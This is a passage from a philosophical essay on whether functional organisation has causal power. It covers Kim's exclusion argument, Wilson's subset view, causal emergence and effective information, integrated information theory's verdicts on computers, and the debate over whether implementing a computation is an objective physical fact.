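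In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) classifies the possible responses by the assumption each denies. Her list also includes assumptions that the list above takes for granted, such as that mental features are real.

| Position | Assumption it denies |
|---|---|
| Substance dualism | Mental features depend materially on physical ones |
| Eliminativism | Mental features are real |
| Epiphenomenalism | Mental features have effects |
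| Reductive physicalism | Mental features are distinct from their physical bases |
| Strong emergentism | Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause |
| Weak emergentism | Except in cases like the two stones, no effect has two distinct sufficient causes at once |

Kim himself favoured reductive physicalism. On his view, your thirst is your brain state, an octopus's thirst is a different physical state, and each has the powers of the state it is. Thirst therefore has effects, but if the two states have little in common, no single property explains why thirsty animals of both species look for water. Kim also doubted that functional definitions capture the felt qualities of experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who have expressed sympathy for epiphenomenalism about these qualities.

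Campbell and Bickhard accept that Kim has refuted non-reductive physicalism, but they blame physicalism. They argue that Kim assumes a bottom level of particles, whereas modern physics describes only processes of various scales and complexity. Processes are already organised, so they see no reason to deny causal power to organisation at higher levels. Their account of physics may be right, but organisation at the bottom level also belongs to the realiser, so a critic can replace the particles in Kim's argument with processes and still ask what the functional property adds.

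### Having some of the realiser's powers

The subset view is an alternative both to identifying thirst with a brain state and to denying that thirst has effects. It holds that a functional property has some of its realiser's powers and no others. Sydney Shoemaker and Wilson have both defended it. *The Subset View of Realization* illustrates the view with a physical property that has six powers.

Imagine two thermostats. One contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, and the other contains an electronic sensor. Each can turn the heating on when the room gets cold (a) and turn it off when the room gets warm (b). The one with the metal strip can also wake a light sleeper with its click (c), while the electronic one can run down a battery (d). The sets of powers are:

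- metal realiser: {a, b, c}
- electronic realiser: {a, b, d}
- being a thermostat: {a, b}

Being a thermostat is a different property from either of its realisers, because each realiser has a power that being a thermostat lacks. *Kim vs. the Subset View of Higher Level Properties* uses this point to escape Kim's dilemma, since a proper subset is not identical with the whole set. The functional property still has effects, because when the room gets cold, the heating comes on through the exercise of the power *a*, which belongs to both the functional property and its realiser.

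So the heating has two sufficient causes, but unlike the stones, they do not act separately, because only one power produces it. Wilson compares this with a plane and its wheels, which both cause the runway to be touched. Closure is also preserved, because a is a power of the physical realiser.

Wilson calls this kind of dependence Weak emergence. A feature S is Weakly emergent from a base feature P at a given time if S depends materially on P and has some but not all of P's powers. P is a feature of the whole arrangement rather than of a single part, so the definition applies to the disputed comparison. Wilson argues that having fewer powers can make a feature distinctively effective. Someone who reaches for a drink because she is thirsty would still have reached for it even with a slightly different physical basis for her thirst. Her reaching therefore depended only on the powers that the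 possible realisers of her thirst share.

Some philosophers, including John Heil and Alyssa Ney, doubt that the smaller set of powers belongs to a real property. Perhaps "thermostat" is just a word for devices that resemble one another in certain ways. Wilson admits she has not ruled this out, but says her opponents need a reason to reject the appearance of higher-level features. This reply defends a belief people already hold, but it will not persuade someone who wants to be shown that functional properties exist.

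The sets also depend on how finely we distinguish powers. The metal strip turns on the heating by touching a contact, and the sensor does it by changing a voltage, perhaps after a slightly different delay. If every such difference counts as a difference in power, the two thermostats share no powers, and {a, b} is not a subset of either set. The view works only if we can describe powers broadly, for example as "turning the heating on". That seems harmless for thermostats, since anyone can check that the radiators get warm, but it would be contentious to assume that a brain and a silicon network share a power because they produce the same experience.

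On the subset view, organisation has no power beyond its realiser's, but it does not need an additional power to have effects.

### Better causes without extra power

In his 1992 paper "Mental Causation", Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for this, but she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo concludes that the triangle's being red has a better claim to be the cause.

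Yablo calls a cause proportional to its effect if it includes everything that made the difference and nothing else. In the pigeon's case, "red" is proportional. "Coloured" leaves out too much, since the pigeon would have ignored a blue triangle. "Scarlet" includes too much, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Being scarlet is a specific way of being red, and Yablo thinks a brain state is similarly a specific way of being in pain. If a man winces and would still have winced with slightly different neurons firing, his pain is a more proportional cause than his brain state.

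The triangle's redness adds no causal power to those of its scarlet colour. A physicist could explain the peck by tracing the light to the pigeon's eye and the signals from there to her neck, without counting redness as a separate contribution. Proportionality therefore adds no new powers, but gives a reason to prefer one description of the cause.

Yablo's test picks out the right cause only if we have already decided which properties are suitable candidates. Suppose the pigeon also pecks whenever someone tickles her. "Seeing red or being tickled" then matches her pecking better than "seeing red" does, yet it sounds wrong to say that this either-or condition caused her to peck at the triangle.

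Interventionists say that one thing causes another if some way of changing the first would change the second, with other causes held constant. The standard account is by the philosopher of science James Woodward (not the Woodward who proposed a collective power to produce experience). On this account, thirst looks like a cause of reaching for a glass, because giving people water reduces their thirst and makes them less likely to reach for one.

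Michael Baumgartner objected that this test, taken literally, counts against mental causes. An experimenter would have to change the thirst while holding its underlying brain state constant, which is impossible if the brain state fixes the thirst. Woodward answered that the experimenter need not hold constant the states on which a feature depends non-causally. That is reasonable, because nobody could meet the stricter requirement. But the more lenient test does not distinguish a mental state that has effects from one that merely accompanies a brain state. Whatever changes the thirst also changes the brain, so an epiphenomenalist expects the same results as someone who thinks the thirst has effects.

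Christian List and Peter Menzies argued that a higher-level cause can exclude a lower-level one. If a thirsty woman's exact brain state had not occurred, a slightly different one probably would have, and she would still have reached for the glass. On their account, her thirst made the difference, not her exact brain state. In *Neural Synchrony and the Causal Efficacy of Consciousness* (2018), David Yates objects to accounts that divide causation into levels. He points out that the physical states still determine that the movement happens, whether or not we call them its cause, so the movement is determined twice over. Effective information is meant to measure this kind of causal fit, but Yates's objection is about what determines the effect, not how well a description fits.

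### Adding a power

Wilson calls her other kind of emergence Strong. A feature S is Strongly emergent from P on some occasion if it depends materially on P and has at least one power that P lacks. Suppose that thirst is Strongly emergent and moves someone's arm through its new power. The movement then has no sufficient physical cause, so closure is false.

Wilson argues that closure fails even if the new power only produces another mental state, such as the desire for a drink. If closure held, P would produce the desire by causing the brain state that underlies it, so the thirst would add no new power.

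Strong emergence is coherent, and experiments could in principle support it, as they could support configurational forces. Wilson cites the weak nuclear interaction as a precedent because physicists accepted it in response to puzzling decays of atomic nuclei, which are complex. But the weak interaction also makes muons decay, and as far as anyone knows muons have no parts. So the precedent shows that physicists will accept a new interaction given enough evidence, but not that any interaction begins only when matter reaches a certain complexity.

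Wilson finds little support at present for Strong emergence in complex systems without minds, and she rejects the usual arguments that consciousness is Strongly emergent. She makes an exception for free will. Someone who argues that organisation has a new power can therefore say clearly what that would mean, but has little evidence for it.

### Yates on shapes and rhythms

Yates thinks that a property can have powers its realisers lack, even when no new force is involved. He argues against Kim's causal inheritance principle. Many physicalists hold that mental properties have physical realisers and inherit their powers from them. Yates agrees about the realisers, but argues that experience may have powers it does not inherit. He accepts inheritance for functional properties, because we define them by a causal role and their realisers fill it, but denies it for shapes and rhythms, which we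 define by what they are like.

His main example is the water molecule. Its two bonds meet at an angle of about 104.5 degrees, so if each hydrogen atom is a distance B from the oxygen atom, the hydrogens are about 1.58B apart. The bend stops the pulls of the two bonds from cancelling out, so the molecule has a dipole moment, with positive charge towards one side and negative towards the other. This is why water molecules line up in an electric field, an effect that microwave ovens use.

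Three plastic balls can have the same geometry as the molecule, so the geometry is multiply realisable. Yates argues that one can deduce the molecule's dipole moment from its basic physical structure only by first deducing its shape. The shape exerts no force of its own, but he says it helps determine what the electrical forces do. He therefore rejects closure for basic physical properties but accepts it for a wider class that includes shapes.

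Wilson replies that physicalists never promised to remove every higher-level term from their explanations. A deduction may have to refer to the shape even if the shape has no new power.

The deduction can avoid using the angle. We can treat the atoms as points, with a charge of +q on each hydrogen and −2q on the oxygen. For any set of charges that add up to zero, the square of the dipole moment is minus the sum, over all pairs, of the product of the two charges and the square of the distance between them. The two oxygen–hydrogen pairs contribute 2q²B² each, and the hydrogen–hydrogen pair subtracts about 2.5q²B². That leaves about 1.5q²B², so the molecule has a dipole moment. If the molecule were straight, the hydrogens would be 2B apart and their pair would subtract 4q²B², making the dipole moment zero.

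This calculation uses only charges and distances, which Yates counts among the realisers. He could reply that the distances matter only because they make the molecule bent. But a straight molecule could not have all these distances, so it is hard to see what power the bend has that the distances lack.

Yates applies the same reasoning to neural synchrony, in which groups of neurons fire in a shared rhythm. When someone attends to something they see, neurons in the visual cortex often fire together at around 40 cycles per second. Suppose one group responds to an apple and another to a pear, and both send signals to a third group that alternates between being receptive and being inhibited. If the apple group is in step with the third group, its signals arrive when the third group is receptive and get through, while the pear group's signals arrive too early or too late.

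Yates argues that in this case the timing of the firings has an effect that the separate firings do not have, and that if synchrony is part of what consciousness is, then experience can have powers its realisers lack. Other materials could share this timing, so he allows for conscious artificial intelligence. He cites evidence that synchrony accompanies conscious experience and attention, but this does not establish that it is part of experience. His argument also would not give a new power to organisation in the functionalist's sense, which is a pattern of causal relations, because Yates agrees that properties defined by their causal role inherit their powers from their realisers.

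### A power to produce experience

Most of these examples concern movement or other physical effects. People also say that brains produce experience, as if this were one more thing that a brain can do. If it is, call it power e. Defenders of organisation then face a dilemma. It is a reconstruction from the arguments above, and neither Kim nor Yates states it in this form. (Yates begins from a related dilemma: identifying mental states with physical ones secures their effects but seems to deny minds to creatures unlike us, while multiple realisability includes those creatures but seems to leave the mental states with nothing to do.)

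Suppose a brain and a silicon network have the same organisation and the same experiences. Either each realiser has e because of its own physical powers, or their shared organisation adds e.

If each realiser has e, someone needs to explain why such different materials share it. The thermostats raise no such puzzle, because an engineer can show how a bending strip turns the heating on and how a sensor does. Nobody has shown how the chemistry of neurons yields experience, still less how the physics of transistors yields the same experience. Unless someone can, it looks like a coincidence that both have e, and the coincidence would recur in every other material able to take on the organisation.

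One could avoid the coincidence by saying that only neurons have e, but that gives up substrate independence. Or one could say that all matter has some basic tendency to produce experience. This would not suit a physicalist like Wilson, because her definition of the physical excludes fundamentally mental powers.

The more natural explanation of the agreement is the organisation that the two realisers share. If this means that organisation adds e, then experience has a source beyond the physical powers of either material, and closure may be false. Suppose someone feels a burn and cries out. If the experience causes the cry, and the cry would not have followed from the physical state alone, closure is false. If the cry does follow from the physical state alone, closure can survive, but the experience either duplicates a physical cause or has no effect.

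A defender might attribute e to the realisers after all by proposing a law that gives e to anything with the right organisation. Wilson similarly allows that a Strongly emergent power is new relative to physical interactions alone, but that the base also has it relative to all interactions, including any non-physical ones. So it hardly matters whether we credit e to the organisation or to its realisers, and the law would be brute either way.

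A functionalist who identifies pain with a functional state can reject the choice by denying that power e exists. A thermostat is a thermostat because it has powers a and b. It doesn't produce its being a thermostat as a further effect, in addition to turning the heating on and off. Likewise, if pain is a functional state, the brain and the silicon network are both in pain because they have the powers in the role. The only laws needed to explain why both are in pain are those that explain how each comes to have these powers.

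An earlier event does produce the pain, in the ordinary sense of causing it. When a hot pan injures a hand, the injury puts the nervous system into the state that is pain. The pain then makes the person pull the hand away, through powers that belong to the pain's realiser. On the subset view, pain has those powers too and adds no new ones.

This answer requires that the role include everything about how pain feels. Wilson defends a related claim, the Phenomenal Incorporation Thesis. She argues that differences in how mental states feel affect what the states can cause, so that their powers fully capture how they feel. Someone who thinks that two people could behave alike in every possible situation while their pains felt different will disagree. Even if every difference in feeling does affect what a state can cause, a psychophysical law could explain this, so the thesis still needs an argument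 that the feeling is its role.

People who think the right organisation generates experience as something additional to that organisation cannot give this answer either. A computational functionalist who says this has reintroduced e and must explain where it comes from.

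## Measuring causal power at higher levels

Kim and his critics argued about causal power without measuring it. In 2013, the neuroscientists Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a measure and calculated that a coarse description of a system can score higher than a fine one. They called this causal emergence. If the score measures causal power, then the fine level does not have all of it, which is a serious problem for the exclusion argument.

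The molecules of a gas, for example, collide in ways that look random, so a physicist can describe them only with probabilities, but exact equations connect the temperature and pressure of the whole gas. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* concludes that the laws of thermodynamics have a stronger causal effect than the dynamics of the molecules. A sceptic will say that those laws merely describe the gas more conveniently, so the measure has to show more than that. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* acknowledges that many arguments for emergence have shown only greater descriptive power.

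### Effective information

Suppose an experimenter sets a system to each of its N states equally often and records which state comes next. Effective information is the average amount that the next state reveals about the state she set. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is:

EI = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / qⱼ)

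Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system goes to state j after she sets it to state i, and qⱼ is the average of these probabilities over all i. Terms in which pᵢⱼ is zero count as zero.

Consider a system with four states:

| Set to | Goes to 1 | Goes to 2 | Goes to 3 | Goes to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

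Every column averages 1/4. Setting the system to 1, 2 or 3 therefore contributes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and setting it to 4 contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, which is about 0.81 bits.

If we group states 1 to 3 as A and rename state 4 as B, A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Each setting contributes log₂ 2, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has about 0.19 bits more effective information than the fine one.

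*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) analyses effective information as determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor. Degeneracy is high when several states lead to the same successor, because it is then hard to tell from the outcome where the system started. In the table above, low determinism keeps the fine score down. If states 1, 2 and 3 all led to state 1 instead, nothing would be random, but degeneracy would still keep the fine score at 0.81 bits, and grouping would again raise it to 1 bit. So causal emergence does not require randomness at the fine level.

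The gap can be much larger. With 999 states that lead at random to one another and one state that leads to itself, the fine score is about 0.01 bits, while the grouped score is still 1 bit. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) makes the point that a grouped score can stay the same while the fine score falls almost to zero.

### Where the extra bits come from

Grouping the states also changes the experiment. Setting the system to A means setting it to 1, 2 or 3, so *When the map is better than the territory* defines a coarse intervention as an average over fine ones. An experimenter who sets A and B equally often sets the four fine states with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas the fine calculation used 1/4 for each.

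Suppose we use the new weights for the fine description too. The system then ends in each of states 1 to 3 with probability 1/6 and in state 4 with probability 1/2. Setting it to state 1, 2 or 3 contributes log₂((1/3)/(1/6)) = 1 bit, and setting it to state 4 contributes log₂(1/(1/2)) = 1 bit. The fine description now also scores 1 bit, so the coarse one no longer has an advantage.

For any grouping of states, the fine description scores at least as high as the grouped one when the weights match, because grouping can only discard distinctions. This is the data-processing inequality from information theory. The extra 0.19 bits came from trying state 4 in half the trials instead of a quarter. The system's causal powers consist in what it would do from each state, and that stayed the same throughout.

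The grouping is still useful. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) compares causal emergence to coding, in which a sender chooses signals that can still be told apart despite noise. To send a yes-or-no message through the four-state system, the sender should use state 4 for "yes" and any other state for "no". This code works well, but choosing it does not improve the system that carries the message.

Hoel could reply that the fine calculation is no more neutral, because any such measure needs weights, and giving each fine state 1/4 is as much a choice as giving A and B 1/2 each. That is true, but it supports only the claim that the coarse description offers a better set of interventions to choose from. Like proportionality, this is a reason to prefer one description of the cause, but it is not evidence of a further power.

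The philosopher Joe Dewhurst reached a similar conclusion in 2021, arguing that effective information supports only an epistemic kind of emergence, which concerns how informative an intervention is when we describe it coarsely. In 2022, Eberhardt and Lee objected that the equal weights come from outside the system, and that averaging makes coarse interventions ambiguous. The ambiguity appears if we change the example so that state 3 leads to state 4 one time in ten, and to states 1, 2 and 3 three times in ten each. The fine score is now about 0.73 bits and the grouped score about 0.89, so the grouping still scores higher. But the grouped table gives A a one-in-thirty chance of leading to B, and no state in A has that chance. The chance is zero for states 1 and 2, and one in ten for state 3.

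*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) would count this against the grouping. It requires that a coarse state can stand in for the fine states it summarises and that the coarse description reproduces the system's dynamics.

Defenders of causal emergence have conceded that overall effective information shows no emergence if one weights a system's states by how often it visits them when left alone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised this as a possible criticism. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts the point but answers that emergence still appears in some individual transitions and on other measures. The journal version, *Consilience in Causation*, reports emergence on more than a dozen measures of causation from different fields, and calls effective information the most conservative of them.

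This agreement is good evidence that the result does not depend on one peculiar formula. It is weaker evidence that higher levels have extra causal power. According to the paper, the measures agree because grouping can raise determinism and lower degeneracy, and all of them are sensitive to both. Their agreement therefore leaves open whether higher determinism and lower degeneracy amount to causal power.

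In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel stopped relying on effective information because he held that it underestimates emergence. The revised theory is meant to identify which of a system's many possible coarse descriptions contribute to its causal workings. Most do not contribute. For example, grouping a computer's logic gates at random gives a poor account of what causes what. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity*, also answers the objection that the fine level is enough to predict everything. It argues that prediction is not causation, since one could in theory predict a thermostat's reading from every particle in the room and still have a poor causal understanding of the thermostat.

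A critic can accept all this about understanding. *Causal Emergence 2.0* itself describes the coarse level as reducible to the fine one, so the coarse level's causal relations follow from those of the particles and their arrangement, both of which belong to the realiser.

### Two counters and integrated information

Albantakis and Tononi also work on integrated information theory, which Tononi originated. According to the theory, experience depends on the causal power that a physical system has over itself. The theory starts from features of experience, such as its unity, and holds that the physical system having the experience must have corresponding causal features. To find them, one measures how much the system's present state constrains its own past and future, and how much of this constraint would be lost if one cut the system into parts in the least damaging way.

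Two small counters show why this differs from effective information. Each has two on-off units and runs through four states before starting again.

- In the one-way counter, unit L switches at every step, and unit H switches only if L was on. Writing H first, the states run 00, 01, 10, 11.
- In the loop counter, unit X copies the last state of Y, and Y takes the opposite of the last state of X. Writing X first, the states run 00, 01, 11, 10.

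Both counters have the same machine table, a ring of four states. Both have 2 bits of effective information, since each state has exactly one successor and no two states share a successor. But in the one-way counter, L affects H and H never affects L. Cutting the influence from H to L therefore loses nothing, so the integrated information of the pair is zero. In the loop counter, each unit affects the other, so any cut loses something. According to the theory, the loop counter is a single entity and the one-way counter is not.

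*Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) distinguishes three of the theory's quantities. System integrated information (φₛ) measures how strongly a candidate system as a whole resists being cut into independent pieces. Under a rule called exclusion, the theory recognises only the candidate with the highest φₛ. A separate quantity, φ_d, measures how much a group of units specifies a cause and an effect that its parts cannot account for. The total, Φ, depends on how many such groups there are and how their causes and effects overlap.

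Φ is measured in ibits, which weight the informativeness of a transition by its probability. Chandaria and colleagues reproduce two networks of six units each to show how much Φ depends on the wiring. One has mostly one-way connections and a Φ of 0.48 ibits, while the other is highly recurrent, with a Φ of 11,452 ibits.

Two machines can therefore run the same program and differ in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives the example of three coin-counting devices with the same outputs and the same sequence of overall states. One splits into two smaller entities because its connections run only from one unit to the other two.

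*Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) presents a similar case as an objection. A designer builds a tollbooth controller with eight internal states and must assign each a string of binary digits. This choice determines whether the finished circuit has feedback. The same is true of the counters, since exchanging the labels 10 and 11 turns one sequence into the other. It seems odd that a choice of labels would decide whether a machine has experience.

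A defender of the theory can reply that the labels matter only because the engineer wires the circuit to suit them. The two counters differ in which part acts on which, so they differ in organisation as defined at the start. Integrated information theory therefore implies that organisation fixes experience but a machine table does not. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) takes the theory to imply that functionalism about consciousness is false, while Chandaria and colleagues call the theory functionalist in a wide sense, because different materials can share the causal structure it requires.

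The tollbooth case leaves a problem about evidence, because if two machines behave identically, no report or reaction could reveal that only one of them has experience. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that many theories based on causal structure are either unfalsifiable or trivial, and that theories based on function are too. So this difficulty gives functionalists no clear advantage.

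A high Φ also does not show that organisation has a power beyond its realiser's. Φ compares an intact system with the same system after a cut, much like comparing a bicycle with a heap of its parts. The realiser corresponds to the whole bicycle, so the comparison does not test whether organisation adds any power to it.

### A computer that simulates four gates

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a computer and the system it simulates. They designed both on paper from simple on-off units. The simulated system, called PQRS after its four units, is recurrent. The computer has 117 units and is a basic stored-program machine, which holds its instructions in memory and carries them out in turn. It reproduces the output of PQRS exactly.

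| | PQRS | Computer simulating PQRS |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Integration of the whole (φₛ) | above zero | zero |
| Φ, in ibits | 391.25 | under 6 |

Chandaria and colleagues give the two figures for Φ. Since the computer as a whole has no integrated information, the few ibits presumably belong to the small pieces it divides into. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) adds that these pieces would have the same causal structures whatever system the computer was simulating. Changing the program would therefore change what the computer does, but not any experience its pieces have.

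Findlay and colleagues conclude that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having the same experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. They add that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly the neurons of a human brain, without replicating human experience.

These calculations assume the theory, so they show what follows if it is true. Chandaria and colleagues point out that PQRS and the computer have the same inputs and outputs but different algorithms. Computational functionalists who think experience depends on how a system computes can therefore accept that the two differ in experience. Refuting their view would require a computer whose program preserved the internal steps of PQRS as well as its output.

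*Only what exists can cause* goes further and denies that the computer as a whole causes anything. Because the computer's integrated information is zero, the paper classes it as "dust" and says that many separate groups of transistors do the causing. This is hard to accept for ordinary causes. If a computer steers an aircraft, most people will say the computer turned it, even if they agree that the turn was entirely due to its transistors.

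Nobody has yet done a comparable calculation for a real computer. *Integrated information theory* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch only suspected that a computer would break down into many small entities, because each element in digital circuitry has few connections. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers has asked why the theory, which describes systems as probabilistic automata, should rule out consciousness in the standard computer design when some of these automata have a Φ above zero. If ordinary computers have a low Φ, the reason must be their wiring rather than their being digital, since *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* describes deterministic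 systems of on-off units with arbitrarily large Φ.

The result may also depend on what counts as a unit. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, object that treating hardware elements as a computer's units is a choice imposed from outside. A unit might instead be a combination of elements that better captures how the system itself is organised. They also question exclusion, the claim that a system can have experience at only one scale. If that claim is wrong, the transistors' low score does not rule out a simulation running on them having experience at its own scale.

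Their alternative is to compare systems by what would happen if someone intervened on their internal parts. They illustrate this with a system of two variables, x and y, and an input u. At each step, x takes the last value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of x and u was 1. (With u held at 1, this is the loop counter.) Kanai and Ma consider three ways of reproducing its output:

- A virtual machine stores x and y in two registers and updates them by the same rule. Setting a register changes everything that follows, just as setting the variable does in the original.
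- An unfolded circuit has a separate pair of units for each time step, with signals running only forwards. No single unit plays the part of y throughout.
- A lookup table stores the right output for every history of inputs. Nothing in it need correspond to y at all.

On Kanai and Ma's criterion, only the virtual machine has the same organisation as the original. If experience depends on this kind of organisation, the virtual machine shares whatever experience the original has. The proof is very short, as they acknowledge, because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. They leave open which scale matters for experience when several scales of a system meet their conditions, and they name effective information as one quantity that might determine this.

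### Applying the measure to a program

Chandaria and colleagues describe a functionalist variant of integrated information theory, which they call CF-IIT. It keeps the idea that experience is integrated causal structure but applies Φ to a machine's abstract organisation instead of its hardware. If a computer ran a program that preserved the organisation of PQRS, it would have the same integration as PQRS under CF-IIT, even though its transistors had almost none.

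Anyone who adopts the variant has to say what the units are. Φ cannot be calculated from a machine table alone, since the two counters have the same table and only one of them is integrated. A programmer could get the same output by writing the four-state ring as two variables that update each other, as two variables of which only one affects the other, or as a single number that goes up by one and returns to zero after three. In the original theory, the physical elements determine the units. The variant could borrow Kanai and Ma's requirement that a physically stable part of the machine carry each variable, and that changing this part change what happens next. But several sets of variables may still meet this requirement. There is a separate dispute about what it takes for a machine to carry out a particular computation.

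It is also unclear how many experiences one computer would have. It might run a program that simulates a second machine, which runs its own program, and each of these has an organisation. Without exclusion, the computer could have several overlapping experiences at once. Exclusion would prevent this, but the variant would then need a reason why only the most integrated organisation counts.

A harder task is to justify using Φ at all. Tononi and his colleagues chose it because they hold that an experience exists for itself, and that only a physical system with power over itself can do so. Someone who detaches the measure from physical power needs another reason to use it. Tononi and Koch argue that a simulated brain has no experience, just as a computer simulating a giant star does not bend space-time around itself. This comparison assumes that experience is like gravity in this respect. A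 defender of the variant can answer that a simulated adder really does add, but that answer assumes that experience is like addition.

When P affects Q in a simulation, a processor reads a stored value for P and writes a new one for Q. Critics might object that the program's variables therefore never act on one another directly, but indirectness cannot be the whole problem, because one neuron also affects another only through a chain of chemical steps. A better objection is that an ordinary computer uses the same few circuits to carry out every such influence in turn, whereas each connection in a brain has its own machinery. The original theory implies that this difference matters for experience and the variant implies that it does not, so both positions need to be justified.

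## Whether computation is a physical fact

In his causal objection, Kim treats organisation as a real feature of its realiser and asks what causal power it adds. A more radical objection is that a computation is not a feature of the machine at all, but only a way of describing physical events. If so, it has no causal powers and could not produce experience.

### Searle's wall and Putnam's stone

John Searle gave two arguments against computational functionalism that are easy to confuse. In the first, from 1980, he imagined a man who knows no Chinese but gives sensible answers to written Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. The man understands neither the questions nor his answers. Searle concluded that following formal rules is not enough for understanding, but he accepted that the man really does follow the rules.

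A program's rules apply to syntax, the formal features of symbols. In 1992 Searle argued that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, because somebody has to treat the physical states as symbols. He claimed that one could interpret the molecules in his wall as running WordStar, an early word processor.

In *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, Schweizer defends the account of implementation that makes such claims possible. On this account, a physical system carries out a computation if and only if some mapping takes its physical states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. Schweizer compares computing with being a table. Whether a piece of wood can hold up a computer is an objective matter, but nothing in the wood makes it intrinsically a table.

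In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam used a mapping of this kind to argue that every open physical system, meaning one that its surroundings act on, realises every finite automaton. For example, an automaton with no inputs might alternate between two states, A and B. A stone sits in the morning sun for five minutes. The sun and air keep changing it, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. We can label its states at successive minutes p₁ to p₅.

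If A is defined as "p₁ or p₃ or p₅" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the stone goes A, B, A, B, A over the five minutes, as the automaton's table requires. Under a different grouping, the stone would go through the states of some other automaton.

Putnam had made a similar concession when he first proposed functionalism. But by 1988 he thought that having a certain functional organisation was nothing more than behaving as if one had it, which would reduce functionalism to behaviourism.

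J. Mark Bishop argues that if the right computation is sufficient for experience, and any object carries out any computation for a while, then rocks, clouds and the economy have experiences, a conclusion he and S. J. Nasuto repeat in *From Maps to Metabolism*. Bishop calls this argument "Dancing with Pixies" and regards its conclusion as a reason to reject computational functionalism.

If all implementation were like the stone's, the causal objection would succeed. The states p₁, p₃ and p₅ have nothing in common except that someone listed them together, so being in A makes no difference to what the stone does next.

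### What would have happened otherwise

Chalmers answered that, besides matching what happened, a mapping must meet two conditions. The physical states must follow one another through reliable causal connections, and the system must be one that would make the right transitions on inputs it never receives. Even if both of the adder's inputs have always been off, turning them on would light its carry lamp. The stone fails this second condition, because a cloud passing over in the second minute would have put it in a state that belongs to neither A nor B, and the mapping would no longer have held.

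Ma and Kanai (2026) say in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that a single path through a system's states can fit many computations, while a real computing mechanism is an organised space of possible paths.

Chalmers saw that requiring only reliable transitions would still count too many objects as implementing a computation. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves through new states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. For any automaton without inputs, one can assign abstract states to the combinations of dial position and clock reading so that the object goes through the automaton's states in the correct order, and would have done so from any other starting state.

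He therefore required the abstract states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system. To implement the adder in this sense, an object must have three distinct units that affect one another as the adder's do, so a clock and a dial do not implement it. This requirement makes implementation similar to organisation as defined at the start.

Schweizer objects that the causal requirement excludes clear cases of computation. A person can do addition with pencil and paper, writing the symbols out again at each step, even though no line of symbols causes the next. Someone could also toss a coin before every step and follow the rule only if it lands heads. If it lands heads every time, he has still done the computation, although no causal law guaranteed that he would.

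The first case leaves out the writer, who reads each line before writing the next, so each line does affect the one after it. The coin case is harder, and ordinary usage may well count it as computation. But a functionalist about experience needs only an account of the organisation that experience requires, and that account does not have to cover everything people call computing. Schweizer partly agrees, since he thinks simple mappings threaten a version of the computational theory of mind that people should reject anyway.

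In 1989, Tim Maudlin identified a problem with appealing to what would have happened. Suppose both inputs of the relay adder are off, so nothing in it moves, and someone drips wax into the "both" relay so that it can no longer close. As long as the inputs stay off, the machine does exactly what it did before, but it is no longer an adder. If a machine's experience depended on its organisation in this way, jamming a part it wasn't using could change or end the experience, even though the machine's activity stayed the same.

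A functionalist can reply that the wax is a physical difference, and that a thing's powers often depend on idle parts, as a lift's safety depends on brakes that may never come on. This reply keeps organisation physical, but it still makes present experience depend on machinery that is currently doing nothing, which many people find hard to believe.

### Piccinini's digits

On Piccinini's mechanistic account, whether a device computes depends on how it works. A computing mechanism processes physical states, which he calls vehicles, according to rules that are sensitive only to certain differences between them. The rules do not depend on the physical medium, so relays and transistors can implement the same ones. Ma and Kanai explain that the account identifies each component by its causal contribution to the mechanism, regardless of how anyone interprets the states.

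A relay shows how a device can group its own states. Any current above a certain strength pulls the arm, and any weaker current leaves it where it is. People choose to call the strong currents "1", but they did not choose where the arm starts to move. The stone has no such threshold separating A from B.

Bishop and Nasuto think that an observer is still necessary. They use an example from Spencer and colleagues (2013), a gate whose output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes "or". The adder's "both" unit is a gate of this kind, so one can see what the reversal does to the whole adder:

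| First input | Second input | Carry output | Sum output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 3 |
| low | high | low | high | 0 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 0 give 2 |
| high | low | low | high | 1 and 0 give 1 | 0 and 1 give 2 |
| high | high | high | low | 1 and 1 give 2 | 0 and 0 give 1 |

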